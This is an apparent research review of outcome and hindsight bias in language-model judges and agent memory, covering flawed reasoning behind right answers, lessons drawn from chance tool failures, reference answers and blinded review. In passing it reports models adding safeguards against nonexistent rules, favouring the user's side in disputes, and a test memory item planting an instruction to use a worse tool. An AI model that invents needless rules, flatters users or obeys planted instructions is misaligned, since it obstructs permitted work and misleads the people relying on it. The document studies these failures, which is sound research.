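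Every flawed solution in the main test had a right answer, so a judge who took a right answer as a sign of sound reasoning would fail there but still do reasonably well on ordinary work. If 12 of every 100 solutions combine flawed steps with a right answer, Claude Fable 5's failure rate of 16.6% would produce about two undeserved full marks per 100 solutions, and GPT 5's rate of 48.4% would produce about six.

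The connection between a right answer and sound reasoning can be much weaker in solutions written by models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored the reasoning of three small models and found flaws behind an average of 58% of their right answers, with a range of 50% to 69% across the models. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) found that the leading models of its time also often reached the right answers to Olympiad problems through faulty reasoning.

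A right answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning, partly because the model may have remembered the answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examined solutions that jump to the right answer from steps that don't lead there. In 83% of these cases, the right answer was among the model's top candidates when it had to answer the same question without any reasoning.

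Even where the answer is strongly connected to the quality of the reasoning, a judge can check the steps directly. Once it has checked everything that matters, the answer, like any outcome, adds no information about that quality. But real judges make mistakes. In *EngTrace* (2025), a set of engineering problems, an arithmetic check and a model judge together found fewer than half of the flawed steps in solutions with right answers. A right answer is therefore no reason to stop looking for mistakes. If the answer is wrong and the judge has found no mistake, it should look again, because there must be one.

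### Grading the answer is a different task

Knowing the right answer does help a judge with another task, deciding whether a response is correct. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had people label 1,200 responses by six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. They then measured how well model judges' verdicts agreed with these labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

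In one task, GPT-4o had to pick the correct response from a pair in which only one was correct. The table shows its agreement with people when it had no reference answer, one it had written itself, or one written by a human expert.

| Reference answer | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Its own | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Human-written | 0.86 | 0.80 |

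The human-written reference made the largest difference where GPT-4o didn't know the answer. When grading single responses, even Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller and weaker model, agreed with people more when using human-written references than GPT-4o did when using references it wrote itself (0.63 against 0.52).

References needed to be correct, but they didn't need to be written by a human. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, its own references worked about as well as human ones after people had confirmed that they were right. Wrong references reduced agreement to 0.21, compared with 0.46 without any reference, because judges rejected correct responses. This is a practical risk, since Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers they checked in MT-Bench, a widely used test, were wrong or inconsistent.

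A reference answer would not necessarily prevent fallacy oversight. The models that Sun and colleagues tested could solve nearly all of the problems, so they effectively had a correct reference already. Recognising that the student's answer was right led them to overlook flaws in the reasoning. A reference with full working might help more, because the judge could compare the steps, but the judge might also penalise a student who used a different valid method. Krumdick and colleagues often included full working in their references, but did not test the grading of reasoning separately.

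The reasoning can also interfere with a judge's grading of the final answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) points out that a judge rating only the answer should not let the reasoning affect the verdict, since flawed reasoning can still end in a correct answer. Ana's answer, for example, deserves full marks even though her reasoning deserves very few. A judge asked for a single "correctness" grade has to decide how to combine the two.

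### How this differs from classic outcome bias

In Baron and Hershey's study, whether a patient survived an operation depended partly on chance, so a death did not prove that the physician was wrong to operate. Arithmetic involves no chance, so correct steps from the same starting point always lead to the same answer, and a wrong answer proves that something went wrong.

A judge is therefore wrong to overlook a flaw in the steps because the final answer is right, but not to lower the grade for a wrong answer, which reflects a real mistake. In the physician's case, by contrast, both the credit for a recovery and the blame for a death are unjustified.

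A judge grading a mathematical solution can also work out the answer in advance, but the reviewer of an operation can't work out its outcome in advance. The judge may then compare its own answer with the solution's instead of checking every step, because comparing answers is much easier. Outcome bias in the medical cases seems to need a different explanation, because the reviewer has no correct result to compare with and still rates the decision by what happened.

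Both errors involve giving a result too much weight when rating what led to it, but a model that makes one does not necessarily make the other. None of these grading experiments also tested its models on a case like the physician's. Both errors may occur in reviews of AI agents, since an agent's result depends partly on its own steps and partly on luck.

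## How a run's result affects a model's review of an agent and the lessons it draws

An AI agent that handles many similar tasks can learn from them without retraining, by reading notes about earlier runs. Designs vary, but the usual cycle is:

1. The agent attempts a task and succeeds or fails.
2. A program, a person or a language-model judge labels the run a success or a failure.
3. A model reads the record of the run and writes a short lesson.
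4. An agent with a similar task reads the lesson in a later session.

A well-chosen tool may fail by chance, such as when a server restarts, or a judge may mislabel a run. If the model that writes the lesson then judges the choice by its result, it turns one unlucky failure into a rule against a good tool. The rule can last a long time because an agent that stops using the tool gets no new evidence that it works.

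*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) re-examined two memory methods of this kind and found that they can amplify the randomness already present in agents' results. When the researchers shuffled the order of the tasks, performance fell by 4.5% instead of rising by the expected 1.5%. They suspect that vaguely specified tasks are partly responsible. The experiment doesn't show whether outcome bias contributed.

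### A good choice that fails by chance

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether a chance result can change an agent's next decision through the lesson drawn from it. The experiment used 256 invented worlds, each with a routine task and two interchangeable tools. In one, the task is to export the night's sales records. The two tools cost the same, but one has succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs (84.2%) and the other in 145 of 240 (60.4%).

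Nakayashiki scripted four previous runs for each world. The agent picked either the better or the worse tool, and the tool either worked or failed with a temporary error. Nakayashiki assigned the results, so they were not evidence of whether the agent had chosen well. A model then wrote a lesson from each run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system. ReasoningBank has separate instructions for successes and failures. After a failure, the model is asked to work out why the run failed and how to prevent the same failure next time.

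A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run. It saw both tools' records, the result of the previous run and one item from memory. This item was either the lesson or a comparison item, such as an irrelevant fact about the task. Eleven current models gave 90,084 valid answers, and Nakayashiki published the protocol before collecting them.

The better tool remained the better choice whatever had just happened. In the sales example, one more failure would lower its success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%. The table shows how often the models still chose the worse tool.

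| Previous run | With the lesson from that run | With an irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool, succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Better tool, failed | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool, succeeded | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool, failed | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The main measure is how much more the previous result mattered when the model had the lesson:

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from 9.7 to 12.6 points. The effect required both learning of the failure and reading the lesson from it. Models with the irrelevant fact learned of the failure but almost never switched, and models that read the lesson but learned that the previous run had succeeded chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

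Good luck had almost no effect. The same calculation for the worse tool gives (0.4 − 0.0) − (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.2 points, and the confidence interval includes zero. One possible reason is that the failure instruction implies something needs fixing, while after a lucky success the tools' records are still evidence against the worse tool. Another is that the scripts had the agent explain its choice when it picked the better tool but not when it picked the worse one. Nakayashiki tested neither explanation.

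### Why some models switched tools

The effect varied widely between models. It was exactly zero for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but 27.7 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35.2 for Qwen 3.8 Max. Each model read only lessons it had written itself, so Qwen may write worse lessons, rely on them more, or both.

Some of the lessons show how the switch happened. After a failed shipping request, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the better tool. After a failed backup, Qwen advised trying the other backup tool immediately, in the same run. That is reasonable advice for recovering from an error, but in the next session Qwen applied it to a new run and started with the worse tool.

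Grok 4.7 went further after a failed software build and wrote that "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check." Here the model rejects the reasoning that had made the choice a good one, which is much closer to outcome bias. Nakayashiki did not count how often each kind of lesson occurred, so the 11.2 points measure how much a chance failure influenced the next decision, but not how harshly the models judged the previous one.

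A model that ignores a bad instruction can still follow a bad lesson it drew itself. In another condition, the memory item told the model, without giving a reason, to use the worse tool. Kimi K3 never followed this instruction in 1,024 answers and Grok 4.7 followed it four times, but their own lessons led them to the worse tool after 12.5% and 10.5% of chance failures, respectively. A developer who tested these models only with planted instructions would have missed this problem.

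### When switching is reasonable caution

A recent failure can be a sign that a tool is still broken. In half of the worlds, Nakayashiki ruled this out by adding a note to the record that there had been no outages and that failures were independent, one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points in those worlds and 18.1 in the others.

If the model in the sales example thinks there is a probability q that the better tool is still broken and certain to fail, that tool's chance of success is 0.842 × (1 − q). This falls below the other tool's 0.604 once q exceeds about 28%, and the model should then switch. But the prompt described both tools as operational that day and their records as stable for months, so 28% seems too high. The models given an irrelevant fact had the same grounds for suspicion, and they hardly ever switched.

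A better defence of the models is that they could not tell where the lesson came from. They were told only that the memory items came from earlier runs, so they might reasonably assume that the lesson was based on more than a single failure. Some of the 18.1 points may therefore reflect sensible trust in what turned out to be an unreliable source. The 4.2 points are harder to excuse, because there an extra sentence in the prompt had ruled out a continuing fault. The two figures come from different worlds, though, so the gap between them only roughly measures that sentence's effect.

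### Changing the instruction for writing lessons

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the writing instruction. One added a note asking the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given only what was known before the result. With this note, the models chose the worse tool after 7.5% of chance failures instead of 11.6%. The other replaced the separate success and failure instructions with a single one and invited the writer to say so if nothing needed to change. This lowered the rate to 3.1%.

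The table shows how often models chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance. It covers the six models with a clear effect under the original instructions.

| Model | Original instructions | Note on decision quality | Single instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
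| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |

Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4, and the note had no clear effect on Qwen or Kimi either. The single instruction did better on average, but it had an advantage in this experiment. After a chance failure of the better tool, the correct lesson was always to change nothing, and the instruction explicitly offered that option. The same instruction might lead an agent to keep using a tool that really had broken, a case Nakayashiki didn't test.

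*Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that an instruction that assumes a fault can lead a model to find one that doesn't exist. The researchers gave five models the logs of a simple board game and asked which safeguards to add. Every move was legal, so no safeguard was needed. When the logs contained a harmless coincidence, a square that came up repeatedly, the models added a safeguard against breaking a nonexistent rule in 15 of 60 runs. They never did so when the logs lacked such a pattern. One model, glm-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 errors. The errors disappeared when the instruction no longer assumed that the games had failed, but they returned when the models worked in a loop that kept every safeguard they added.

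*Lessons from Luck* covers only a small part of how agents learn. Each model read a single lesson once, the tasks were invented, and no tools ran. Real agents collect many lessons, which might compound a mistake or dilute it. No memory item reported the failure without giving advice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the advice from that of a second reminder of the failure.

### Past cases with a recorded decision

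Some systems store past cases instead of lessons. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the facts of such cases separately from their recorded outcomes. These outcomes were decisions to approve or deny a request, so they did not depend on luck. The experiment is still relevant to memory because it measures how much a model relies on the facts of a past case and how much on the recorded decision.

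The main experiment used 65 requests, such as refund and warranty claims, under nine public policies. All were close calls for the main model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With each request, the model saw three past cases that differed from it only in a few facts, which made them clearly deserve approval or denial. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the new request.

| Decision recorded for the past cases | Past cases deserved approval | Past cases deserved denial |
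|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "denied" to "approved" raised approvals by 33.6 points in the first column and 44.6 in the second, an average of 39.1. The facts had the opposite effect, since without recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved fewer requests after seeing cases that deserved approval. For example, one Airbnb guest's complaint that the hot water ran out after ten minutes looked like a minor inconvenience next to cases where guests had no hot water at all.

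Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions. Yao and colleagues found no such tendency in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. But the facts moved all six models in the same direction as DeepSeek, by 13 to 41 points, so removing the recorded decisions from memory would not make the cases neutral.

Following a past decision can be sensible, because it may show how an organisation interprets a vague rule. It is harder to justify here, because the models were instructed to apply the written criteria and many of the recorded decisions contradicted the facts of their own cases. Telling DeepSeek not to rely on recorded decisions reduced their effect only from 39.0 to 29.1 points. Warning it that the decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 21.8 points.

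Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol resisted both the unlucky lessons and the recorded decisions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 resisted only the lessons.

### Scoring success and conduct separately

Both experiments measure what a model decides next. They don't show whether a model would give the same conduct a lower grade after a bad result. To study that, researchers have to ask the model about conduct and success separately.

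In *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed 1,302 recorded runs of agents that use websites. They judged whether each run achieved its goal, whether the agent took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, and whether it repeated itself without making progress. An agent that buys the product the user wanted along with several irrelevant ones can succeed and still get a bad mark for side effects.

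Language-model judges were much worse at assessing side effects than success. The experts agreed with GPT-4o mini 61.5% of the time when it called a run successful, but only 7.2% of the time when it reported side effects. Newer judges are more reliable when they call a run successful. On 292 of these runs, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that such calls were right 77% to 89% of the time, although the judges recognised only 35% to 65% of the successful runs.

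Asking a judge separate questions doesn't guarantee independent answers. Lù and colleagues' judge answered all three questions in one response, so its judgment that a run had succeeded may have affected its answer about side effects. Asking each question in its own session would avoid some of this influence, but the transcript would still show how the run ended.

A judge also needs to see the agent's steps. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, copied correct runs of a customer-support agent and inserted one fault into each copy, such as issuing a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults. When the same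 model saw every step and had to check each one, it caught all the faults of these four kinds and flagged none of the 100 correct runs.

Mohammadi's pairs show that a model can detect a bad process even when the reply is unchanged. A test for outcome bias must instead keep the process the same and vary the result.

### A false note about the result

The closest experiment to such a test is in *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026). The judges read an agent's full transcript and could inspect the files or database the agent had worked on. Each judge first decided whether the run had succeeded, then judged it again with an added note claiming that an expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict.

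A note falsely reporting the run's result led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks. In one case, the agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived but still marked the run as a failure. The two Claude judges usually made this kind of error, reaching the right conclusion and then abandoning it to agree with the note. On four of the five sets of tasks, false reports of failure reversed more correct verdicts than false reports of success did.

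The judges rated whether the run had succeeded, not whether the agent had decided well, so this isn't outcome bias. The note was also an expert's opinion, which a judge has some reason to trust. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 30% of its wrong first verdicts after a correct note and 18% of its correct ones after a false note. Even so, if a false note can override a fact that a judge has just checked, a real failure could easily affect a less definite judgment, such as whether the agent's choice was reasonable.

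### Blame from the agent's side and the reviewer's

The lesson drawn from a failure can also depend on who reviews it. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances but other people's failures on those people. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models for the same pattern in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, using 200 invented failures that each had two plausible explanations. For example, a timeout could be due to a slow server or to the agent's settings. Each model judged every failure twice, once playing the agent that failed and once as an outside reviewer, and had to blame either the agent or something external.

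In 31% of the 100 failures involving two agents, DeepSeek-V3.2 blamed something external when it took the agent's role but blamed the agent when it took the reviewer's. It did the reverse in 8%. If random inconsistency is equally likely in both directions, the role accounts for a difference of about 23 percentage points. For GPT-5.1, the two rates were 23% and 3%. In the 100 failures involving an agent and a human user, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles 94% of the time, so it rarely changed its answer.

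Every case ended in failure, so the experiment can't measure an outcome effect, but it suggests how role and result might combine. ReasoningBank's instruction presents the run as the work of "an agent", which puts the model that writes the lesson closer to the reviewer's role. The model might then find fault more readily after a chance failure than if it were reviewing its own run. Li and colleagues did not test this.

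### What a fixed-transcript test would look like

No published experiment appears to have kept an agent's transcript fixed, changed only the result, and asked a model to rate the agent's decisions. Nakayashiki's scripted runs already provide most of the material, since each choice of tool appears with both a success and a failure. A test could follow the same plan as the crane example:

1. Cut the transcript immediately after the decision, before anything reveals the result.
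2. Make versions that end in success, in failure and with no result, and have the model rate the decision in each.
3. In other sessions, ask how likely a failure was before the tool ran.
4. Give the same transcripts and questions to people.

As with the crane, the transcript should give the odds (here the tools' success rates) when the model rates the decision, but not when it estimates the probability. For the ratings, the transcript should also state that failures are independent.

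Where the transcript is cut matters because agents react to the results of their actions. An agent that gets an error message may apologise or try another tool. If a researcher kept those steps and changed only the final label from "failure" to "success", the label would contradict the rest of the transcript. The test would then measure whether the judge accepts the label, much as Brown and colleagues' experiment did.

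The test should include both good and bad decisions. An unbiased judge would rate a good choice that failed above a bad choice that succeeded. If the judge reversed that order, a developer who used its ratings to train or select agents would be rewarding luck. The scripts would need one correction first, because the agent currently gives a reason only when it chooses the better tool.

Real transcripts are harder to use because nobody knows in advance which decisions were good. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) offer a partial solution in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They restarted a coding agent many times from different points in 47 failed runs and measured how often it succeeded. If the success rate falls sharply after a step, that step probably harmed the agent's chances. The measure averages over many continuations, so it depends much less on luck than the result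 of a single run.

Shen and colleagues compared these rates with the judgements of four language models asked to find the first mistake in each run. The prompt left out the result and set an ex ante standard, defining a mistake as something wrong "given the evidence available to the agent at that point". At 66% of the steps the judges picked, the agent's chance of success did not fall. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. Even strong judges may therefore criticise a run without knowing how it ended, so a fixed-transcript test would still need its no-result version.

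A fall in the success rate doesn't prove that a decision was bad. In one run, the agent's successes fell from 9 of 32 restarts to none of 32 after it began looking for a bug in the wrong part of the code. If the evidence at that point favoured that part, the agent made a reasonable choice that turned out badly. To find out whether it did, someone would have to review the evidence without knowing where the bug was.

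## What reduces the bias: warnings, instructions and withholding the outcome

The easiest remedy is to add a warning to the prompt while still showing the judge the outcome. In 2025, Wang and Redelmeier added a single sentence to ten medical cases: "Please keep in mind cognitive biases and other pitfalls of reasoning." The warning reduced overall bias by only 6.9%, although the model's answers became 50% longer and discussed cognitive biases more than 100 times as often.

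The 6.9% is an average over cases about different biases, so the warning may have helped more or less when the bias came from a patient's death. The warning didn't remove any bias completely. A 6.9% reduction would reduce the 85-point gap in GPT-4's earlier ratings of the emergency treatment to about 79 points.

The extra discussion was mostly irrelevant. Glover's magazine article about the experiment, *In the era of AI, cognitive biases are not exclusive to humans*, reports that only 5% of the warned answers identified the right bias. Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or idea, came up most often, in 16% of the answers, but was irrelevant to all ten cases.

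A warning that names the bias may work better than a general one. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compare pairs of answers and told them which bias to watch for, such as a preference for whichever answer came first. They concluded that this reduced the six biases they tested, which did not include hindsight or outcome bias. Nakayashiki's note on decision quality was also specific, and it reduced bad tool choices after a chance failure. A developer who asks a model to review decisions knows which bias to expect, and so has little reason to use the general warning.

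### Spotting the bias in a text

A warning about hindsight bias is unlikely to help a model that can't recognise it. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tested whether models can find it in other people's writing. In 50 news articles, two annotators marked passages likely to trigger any of nine biases in a reader, and Fettach settled the final labels. For hindsight bias, these were passages that made an outcome seem more predictable than it was. Eleven articles had at least one.

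Six models then looked for the same triggers after reading ten annotated articles as examples. On average, they reported hindsight bias in 7.5 articles. Fettach and De Bie scored the models with F1, which is lowered by both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect result. Five models scored between 0.42 and 0.62, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.13. It reported hindsight bias in 1.7 articles on average, and its score implies that it correctly found about one of the eleven.

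Eleven articles are too few to rank the models confidently. The models also had only a one-line definition of each bias, while the annotators had a full codebook. But the models over-reported some other biases. For example, they reported negativity bias in 39 articles instead of 23, often because a passage contained negative words. They may have missed hindsight bias because it has no such obvious vocabulary.

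None of this shows whether a model that spots hindsight bias also avoids it, because the models in BAIT never estimated a probability or judged a decision themselves. Two findings give reason to doubt that it does. Most of Baron and Hershey's students said that outcomes should not count, but their ratings still depended on outcomes. Wang and Redelmeier's model wrote about bias at length but was still biased. A proper test would give the same models both tasks and check whether those that spot the bias most reliably also show the smallest outcome effects.

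### Telling the judge to ignore what it knows

An instruction to ignore the outcome is harder to follow than a warning, because the model has to work out what it would have answered without a particular fact. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured how well two models do this. The facts to ignore were a person's race and gender and, in a second experiment, which side of a dispute the user was on. Their method would work just as well for outcomes, which they did not test, because it compares each answer with the one the same model gives when it has never seen the fact.

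The first experiment used 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 received each decision with eight combinations of race and gender, and once with neither. Christian and Mazor measured the answers in logits. Here a logit is a unit on the scale of log odds:

log odds = ln(probability of "yes" / probability of "no")

The table shows the average distance, in logits, between each model's answers and its own blinded answers. A model that gives both answers a probability of 50% has a logit of 0. From there, an increase of 1.34 logits raises the probability of "yes" to 79%, and an increase of 3.85 raises it to 98%.

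| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version, shown after the full one | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction made the answers less like those given without knowledge of the outcome. The instruction most similar to Fischhoff's request to answer as if one did not know the outcome had the largest effect in this direction. Even a redacted copy of the case didn't help while the full version was still in the conversation.

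These distances may look worse than they are in practice. A change from 99% to 99.99% is about 4.6 logits, but the answer is "yes" either way. The instructions also mostly reduced the differences between racial and gender groups. Much of the added distance came from a general shift in how readily the models said "yes".

The same thing could happen with outcomes. The invented ratings for the crane were 1.4 in the control, 1.6 after the calm afternoon and 0.8 after the accident. If an instruction to ignore the result changed the last two to 2.6 and 2.4, the outcome effect would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. But the average distance from the control would rise from 0.4 to 1.1, because the model would approve of the manager far more than if it had never heard the result. A test of such an instruction should therefore report both the outcome effect and the average distance from the control.

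An instruction can also reverse a bias. In the second experiment, GPT-4.1 favoured whichever side of a dispute the user was on, by 9.34 logits on average. When Christian and Mazor told it not to, it favoured the other side by 5.94 logits.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to hindsight and outcome bias. Developers train models specifically not to discriminate, so a mention of race may trigger a learned correction that a mention of a fallen crane would not. Both models are also fairly old, and Christian and Mazor measured one-word answers given without reasoning first.

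### The same instruction with outcomes

Jhang tested newer models for hindsight bias and told them to set the revealed outcome aside. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at two settings) all gave slightly lower probabilities than they had forecast without the outcome, which is the opposite of hindsight bias. Jhang couldn't determine the cause.

Jhang also asked for the same prediction without the instruction to set the outcome aside. Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were then 3.93 percentage points higher, and those of Gemini 3.8 Flash at its higher setting were 0.85 points higher. The instruction therefore lowered the estimates, but there was little bias for it to remove. Sonnet's estimates with the instruction had been more than 1.84 points below its original forecasts, so without it they were at most about two points above them. Even without the instruction, the question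 asked for a prediction based on the situation, which may have been enough to suggest ignoring the outcome.

Instructions work less well on outcomes a model learned in training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments, 201 about events that every model's training data covered and 276 about events after the data ended. The prompt told the models to use only what people knew before January 2023. If they had done so, they should have forecast both groups about equally well.

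Li and colleagues scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. The models did much better on events they already knew about, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress.

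Difficulty can't explain the whole gap, though the later questions may have been harder. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better than GPT-5.1 (0.136 against 0.204) on events from the last three months of 2024, which fell within DeepSeek's training data but not GPT-5.1's. Yet GPT-5.1 was slightly the better forecaster on events that neither model could know about.

A developer who checks only whether a judge mentions the outcome in its reasoning could easily miss the outcome's influence. When Li and colleagues had models reason step by step, 98.8% of the written reasoning from models trained for reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cut-off. Yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others, 0.097 against 0.067.

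Jhang's more encouraging results came from newer models and from outcomes stated in the prompt. A model can easily identify a stated outcome and set it aside, but its knowledge of a famous election may influence a forecast even if it never retrieves the result as a separate fact. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because the two studies used different models and measures.

### Thinking about how else it could have gone

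Psychologists have had some success with a different instruction, asking people to explain outcomes that didn't happen. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988) gave 194 neuropsychologists a patient's history and three possible diagnoses. The researchers told some participants which diagnosis was correct and asked what probability they would have given each one without knowing the answer. Fewer participants showed hindsight bias when they first had to write down one reason each diagnosis might be right.

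This agrees with Fischhoff's explanation that people quickly build a coherent story around the outcome. Giving reasons for the other diagnoses reminds them of facts that don't fit the story. A model reviewing the crane accident could do the same by listing both the earlier signs that the afternoon would stay calm and the earlier signs of danger.

Jhang tested a loosely related method, in which the model gives five probability estimates, each with a weight, and the researcher takes the weighted average. The study covered anchoring, hindsight, base rates, conjunctions (judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone) and default options, but not outcome bias. The model gives alternative numbers rather than alternative explanations, so the study does not test the method Arkes and colleagues used.

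Using five estimates instead of one did not reliably reduce hindsight bias. At the higher setting, it moved Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers 4.53 percentage points towards the revealed outcome. With a single estimate, the model's answers had been more than 2.42 points below its forecast, so the change may have brought them closer to the forecast or carried them up to two points past it. At the lower setting, a shift of 1.64 points was no longer statistically reliable once Jhang allowed for a missing answer.

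When Jhang asked how likely the revealed outcome was to be true, requesting five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's average error by 10.68 points but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.19. Asking for a range of numbers can evidently lower the probability a model assigns to a fact it has been given.

Asking a judge only to explain its verdict has had mixed effects. Sumita and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that 80% of people preferred one of two answers, then repeated the test with the majority on the other side. GPT-3.5 followed the majority both times in 52% of pairs, and in 37% when it had to give a reason. But giving reasons slightly increased its preference for longer answers. A model that has rated a decision badly because of its result can usually produce a reason for the rating, so before rating a decision it should explain how the decision might have turned out well.

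### Asking a copy that never saw the outcome

Blinding means withholding the outcome from the judge. People can't forget an outcome on request, but a model that has seen it can send the case, without the outcome, to a fresh session of itself. That session's answer shows how the model would have judged the case without hindsight, so nobody has to rely on the original session's guess.

Christian and Mazor gave their two models a tool for sending a redacted prompt to a copy of themselves, but the models seldom used it. When instructed to ignore race and gender, Qwen called a copy in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. Their redactions were also imperfect. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but under the same instruction it left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender in 33% of its calls, and Qwen did so in 78%.

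Christian and Mazor therefore wrote correct redactions themselves and showed each model the answer from its blinded copy. This worked better than any of the instructions. Both models usually adopted the copy's answer, which brought them closer to their blinded judgments. Neither showed significant bias for or against any racial or gender group.

The method was less successful in the disputes. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't, so some of the bias returned. Christian and Mazor interpret this as knowing favouritism. Whatever the reason, a judge that has seen the outcome could also accept blind ratings selectively, for example by overruling a favourable rating after an accident but not after a success.

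For outcomes, a developer can easily avoid both weaknesses by having a program cut the record at a fixed point, so the model doesn't have to redact it, and by using the blind rating directly. This should remove any effect of an outcome that appears only after the cut. The rating may still be wrong for other reasons, such as a general tendency to be lenient.

### A two-stage review

Developers can't always discard the outcome, because finding out what happened may also bring to light something the decision maker knew. A two-stage review allows for this:

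1. A fresh session reads the record up to the decision, rates the decision and gives its reasons.
2. A program saves the rating so that later sessions can't change it.
3. Another session sees the saved rating, the outcome and anything the investigation found. It may request a change only if it names a new fact that the decision maker knew, or could have known, at the time.
4. If the request meets that condition, a third session rates the decision again from the original record and the new fact, still without the outcome.

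In the last step, the session that was told about the accident can only point to evidence. A blind session then decides how much that evidence matters and chooses the new rating.

Suppose the crane has toppled and the blind session has rated the manager's decision 1.4. The table shows three reasons the informed session might give for lowering that rating. All ratings are invented.

| Reason for a change | Does it qualify? | Final rating |
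|---|---|---|
| The accident shows that the risk was too high | No, this is only the outcome | 1.4 |
| Engineers found a crack that no inspection could have revealed | No, the manager could not have known | 1.4 |
| That morning, the manager had read that the wind alarm was broken | Yes | −0.7 |

Outcome bias can still return if investigators look for new facts only after accidents. Suppose 100 managers make the same decision and all receive a blind rating of 1.4, but 20 of them had read a report that the alarm was broken. Gusts topple 10 cranes, at the same rate in both groups, so two of the managers whose cranes fell had read the report and eight hadn't. Investigators discover this and the two managers' ratings drop to −0.7, which lowers the average rating after an accident to (2 × −0.7 + 8 × 1.4) / 10 = 0.98. Nobody searches the files of the other 90 managers, so their average stays at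 1.4.

The outcome effect is now 0.42, although every rating was fair given the facts the judge had. Eighteen managers who knew about the broken alarm have escaped criticism because the weather was calm. If investigators searched all 100 files, the average would be 0.98 in both groups and the effect would disappear. If searching every file is impractical, they could search a random sample of the successes.

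Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on outcome bias. Christian and Mazor's results support blind sessions, but not the rule about new facts, which works only if the informed session or a person applies it strictly. The procedure also requires two or three sessions per decision, while an ordinary review needs one.

### Where blinding falls short

A record can reveal the outcome well before its last line, for example through a discharge summary or an agent's response to an error message. The prompt can also reveal it. If a company reviews decisions mainly after something has gone wrong, the heading "incident review" signals a bad outcome. The heading would not reveal the outcome if the company used it for a mixture of failures and successes.

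If the model already knows the outcome from training, cutting it from the text may not help. Jia removed dates and other identifying clues from the economic data, and only one of 6,396 model answers then contained a dated reference. This is somewhat reassuring, but Jia also cites earlier research in which models kept their advantage on past events after researchers had anonymised the companies or people involved. Some researchers avoid the problem by training models only on text from before a given date, though such models may not be the best judges for other purposes.

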